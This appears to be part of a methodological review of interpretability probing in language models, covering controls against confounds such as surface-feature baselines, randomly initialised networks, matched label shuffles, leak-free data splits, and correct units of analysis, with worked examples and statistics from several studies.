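Selectivity can be low because the hidden states clearly identify each word, as well as because the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a fixed label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common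 label for new words.

High selectivity is also imperfect evidence that a representation encodes a property, because a confound can produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But suppose most concrete words in a study are common and most abstract ones are rare. A probe that detects only frequency might score 90% on the real task but would score about 50% on the control task, because random labels are unrelated to frequency. Its selectivity would be 40 points, all due to the confound.

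### Classifiers that see only surface variables

A surface-only classifier, such as Di Cicco's predictor based on prompt length, tests for a confound directly. The researcher trains and tests it on the same items as the probe, and only the amount by which the probe outperforms it can count as evidence that the probe detects more than surface features.

The comparison is most informative for texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built a set of such texts for probes that predict three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something, as a booking does. Joint accuracy is the share of requests for which all three predictions are right.

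The team trained the probes on the last prompt token's hidden state for 1,600 requests and trained three baselines on the text of the same requests. The table shows the joint accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probes | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
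| Embeddings from another model | 84.13% | 37.27% |

On ordinary requests, the baselines came within 8 to 11 points of the probes, so wording alone predicts most of the answers. One misleading request gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock", then asks for that number. The title suggests that answering requires checking live stock, although the request contains the answer.

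The probes' accuracy fell by 34 points on the misleading requests, but their lead over the best baseline grew to 22 points. Probes in three other models scored between 58% and 62%. If the probes had relied only on the cues that the baselines used, they should have scored about as low as the baselines. The larger lead therefore suggests that the probes also used other information, though misleading wording still affected them. When the misleading cue concerned calculation, Llama's probe was correct about calculation only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

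Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, so the requests may share other patterns. Choo and colleagues also did not test whether the models they studied use this information to choose tools.

### Randomly initialised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false positives in language models and proposes a test against networks with random weights:

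1. Compute the score for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights with random ones and repeat the whole analysis. Do this B times.
3. Compute p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high)/(B + 1).

If two of 99 random networks match the trained one, p is 3/100, or 0.03.

The paper applied this test with 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. A random network still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, so an average over the tokens contains some information about which words a review uses. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers significantly beat the random networks. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already available from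 the token embeddings.

What the test measures depends on which weights are randomised. In Pythia-160M, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers. A linear regression on the embeddings of place names predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. With trained layers, R² was significantly higher than this by the end of the network. A map-like pattern in the hidden states therefore comes partly from the embeddings, and randomising only the layers measures what the trained layers add.

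Comparison with a random network cannot rule out a template confound, because the trained network may have learned to represent the template. Devbunova's standard probe, for example, responded to the layout of benchmark questions. A trained model has seen many lists of lettered options and may represent them clearly at the last token, while a random network may preserve little information about them. A probe that detects only the layout could then score 99% in the trained network and 60% in the random one. The gap would be due to training, but only because training taught the model to recognise layouts.

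Random networks also represent some surface variables. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) explains how an untrained GPT2-XL represents sentence length. A function in each feed-forward block turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, which shifts every token's vector in a similar way. If the shift is 0.3 along some direction and the researcher sums the vectors in each sentence, the shift adds 3 to the total for a 10-token sentence and 6 for a 20-token sentence. A high score from a random network can therefore mean that length predicts the property under study.

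### Shuffling labels within matched groups

A permutation test shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and repeats this many times to measure how high the score can get by chance. Shuffling across all items also breaks any link between the labels and surface variables, so a probe that relies on those variables passes the test easily. Shuffling only among items with similar frequency and length preserves that link.

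Suppose a study uses 100 common words, 80 of them concrete, and 100 rare words, 20 of them concrete. A probe that detects only frequency would classify every common word as concrete and every rare word as abstract.

| Labels | Concrete among common words | Concrete among rare words | Accuracy of the frequency probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% |
| Shuffled across all words | about 50 of 100 | about 50 of 100 | about 50% |
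| Shuffled within each group | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% |

The probe scores far higher than expected under the first kind of shuffle, but no higher than expected under the second. A probe that also detected concreteness would score above 80% on the original labels.

As with matched word lists, the groups need to be narrow, but narrow groups allow few distinct shuffles. Four groups that each contain one concrete and one abstract word allow only 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16. A researcher who reports the best of several layers should also pick the best layer in every shuffled run, because picking the best layer raises the score even when the labels are random.

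### A matched-control analysis of Pythia-160M

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these controls. It studied the vectors that Pythia-160M uses to score possible next tokens, not its hidden states, at 32 checkpoints from the start of training to the end. For each of 35 categories from the lexical database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, the researchers trained a probe to separate the category's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the two classes and is 0.5 for guessing. The median across categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end.

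They ran three controls at every checkpoint:

- A metadata-only probe saw each token's frequency in a sample of text, its length in characters, the norm of its vector, whether it began with a space, and its type, such as digits or lowercase letters.
- Matched random sets replaced each category with random tokens that had similar metadata.
- Within-bin shuffles exchanged the category labels among tokens with similar metadata.

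Metadata alone predicted some categories well early in training, but the main probes had higher median accuracy from step 512 of 143,000 onward. By that step, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both the random sets and the shuffles, and all 35 did by step 1,000.

For each category, He and colleagues used 20 random sets and 20 shuffles. If a real category were no different from its 20 shuffled versions, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. Even a category that beats all 20 by a wide margin therefore has p = 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for testing 35 categories would divide that threshold by 35, to 1/700, and reaching it would take at least 699 shuffles.

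The 35 results together are much stronger evidence than any one of them, because only two or three categories would exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffles at a given checkpoint by chance alone.

The random sets did not control for variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog". In the test set, 37% of the category tokens had a variant in the training set. Random sets probably contain few such pairs, so the overlap would have raised scores mainly for the real categories. When the team kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.841. One category, with 24 tokens from only 14 words, never rose above chance. The other 34 still exceeded the original thresholds from step 1,000 onward, though the team did not recompute those thresholds for the new split.

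Frequency and length therefore do not explain the result. Part of speech might explain some of it, because the controls were not matched for part of speech. A probe for animal nouns could do fairly well just by detecting nouns.

### Item order and data splits

Items other than variants of a word can also link the training and test sets. Feghhi and colleagues found a larger problem in research that predicts brain activity from hidden states. They reanalysed three datasets on which GPT2-XL had earlier scored highest among 43 models. In the main dataset, people read short passages in a scanner, which recorded one image of brain activity after each sentence.

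Brain images taken close together in time tend to be similar whatever the person reads. The earlier work shuffled the sentences before splitting them, so sentences from one passage could be in both the training and test sets. A model could then predict a test image from training images taken just before or after it.

To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no linguistic content, whose features record only the order of the items. For two passages of three sentences each, the middle sentences might have the features (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5). Features overlap between sentences from the same passage but not between sentences from different passages.

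With shuffled splits, the item-order model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments of the main dataset, and item order accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In a second dataset, where people listened to stories, the item-order model's R² was 103.6 times that of GPT2-XL. The ratio is so large partly because GPT2-XL's R² was very low. It must have been below 0.01, since R² cannot exceed 1. In a third dataset, recorded with electrodes while people read single sentences, the item-order model did 92% as well as GPT2-XL.

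The split also changed which layers seemed most similar to the brain. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while its middle layers scored highest when each passage was kept entirely in either the training set or the test set.

Splitting the data by passage removed the advantage of item order, but position and length still mattered. In the main dataset's two experiments, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for 98% and 100% of the variance that an untrained GPT2-XL explained. For the trained model, they accounted for 39% and 61%. Adding word vectors that ignore context raised these figures to 81% and 90%. In the electrode data, word position accounted for 82% of the variance that the trained model explained. In the story data, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

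Given these results, the datasets provide little evidence that the model and the brain process context in similar ways. The results do not show that surface variables alone explain the match between model and brain, because the word vectors also contain meaning. Feghhi and colleagues note that datasets with more recordings per person might show a larger role for complex features.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested 19 language models on 243 sentences from the main dataset. Setting the position encodings to zero lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, with larger drops in GPT-type models than in encoders. Models with a similar design trained on proteins instead of text showed no alignment with the brain, so a network's design and position encodings are not enough to produce alignment in this test.

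Parra's result does not show how much position itself predicts brain activity, because removing the positional encodings from a trained model disrupts everything it computes from word order. The encodings also mark a token's place in the input, whereas the reanalysis of the same dataset measured a sentence's place in its passage. Parra describes five 80/20 splits but does not say whether they kept sentences from the same passage together, so item order or a shared topic may also have raised the scores.

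Hidden-state studies have the same problem when they split tokens at random, because tokens from one text then appear in both the training and test sets. He and colleagues acknowledge that, in a separate test on small models, positions from the same block of 2,048 tokens could be in both sets. Keeping each document, prompt or word family in only one set avoids this.

### Tokens or prompts as the unit of analysis

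Significance tests usually assume that observations are independent, but tokens from one prompt share a topic and wording, and each depends on the tokens before it. Treating them as independent observations is a form of pseudoreplication.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the tokens correlate. If a prompt has m tokens, each with variance σ², and every pair correlates at ρ, the variance of their average is

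(σ²/m)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The correlation divides the effective sample size by the factor in square brackets. With 15 prompts of 60 tokens and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8, so the 900 tokens carry about as much information as 70 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they carry only as much as 15.

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, measured the effect in a study of hallucination, the production of false or baseless text. Korun wrote three groups of 15 prompts for GPT-2: nearly empty prompts such as "It is", ambiguous prompts, and prompts that combine unfamiliar technical terms. GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens, giving about 900 tokens per group. Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

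One measure was the highest cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and the centre of any cluster of hidden states. The ambiguous and technical groups differed significantly on this measure in 16 of the 20 runs when each token counted as one observation, but in only one run when each prompt did. Across comparisons, tests over tokens were significant 4 to 16 times as often as tests over prompts.

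A test with 15 prompts per group can easily miss a moderate difference, so Korun goes too far in concluding that these differences in direction are not real effects. For example, the norm of the hidden states was lowest for the technical prompts in 19 of 20 runs, but the difference from the nearly empty prompts was significant in only four. Korun estimates that at least 30 prompts per group would be needed to detect an effect of this size 80% of the time. The effect corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, for which the standard calculation for normally distributed data gives about 60.

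The 20 runs all used the same 45 prompts, so they are not independent replications. Their agreement shows that the result is stable for those prompts, but not that it would hold for new ones.

The clearest difference was in the input embeddings of the generated tokens, whose norms were higher after technical prompts than after ambiguous ones. The difference was significant in 18 of 20 runs, even when each prompt counted only once. But Korun attributes it to rarer words in the continuations and acknowledges that rare tokens in the technical prompts may be a confound. Counting each prompt once removed the false replication but did not remove the effect of word frequency.

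### Correlations from a few tasks

The right unit of analysis can be larger than a prompt. A function vector is a difference-of-means direction that makes a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to the hidden states. An earlier study extracted function vectors with eight templates for each of three tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. More similar vectors seemed to transfer worse, with a correlation of −0.572 between the cosine similarity of two templates' vectors and how well one template's vector worked on the other's prompts.

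*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the analysis with 12 tasks and six models. The correlation was +0.013 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and ranged from −0.199 to +0.126 across the models. The task explained 40–59% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and the cosine added at most 1.1 percentage points.

In the earlier study, function vectors hardly worked for two of the three tasks, so the correlation mostly reflected differences between tasks. Three points are far too few to establish a correlation. Two sets of three numbers drawn independently from normal distributions have a correlation stronger than 0.572 in either direction about 61% of the time. With 12 numbers in each set, this happens about 5% of the time. But the number of tasks may not be the only reason for the change, because the three original tasks shared template wording and the new ones did not.

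The correlation was still negative in both Mistral models, at −0.199 and −0.187. In the instruction-tuned model, the average correlation within tasks was +0.139, so the negative sign came from differences between tasks, as in the earlier example of short and long numbers.

Nadaf reports p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁹⁶ for the correlation of −0.199. With the 672 template pairs available for each model, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The reported value requires roughly 10,000 data points, so the test probably counted each pair at many layers. Even the 672 pairs are not independent, because they come from only 12 tasks. With 12 independent points, a correlation must exceed 0.576 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.
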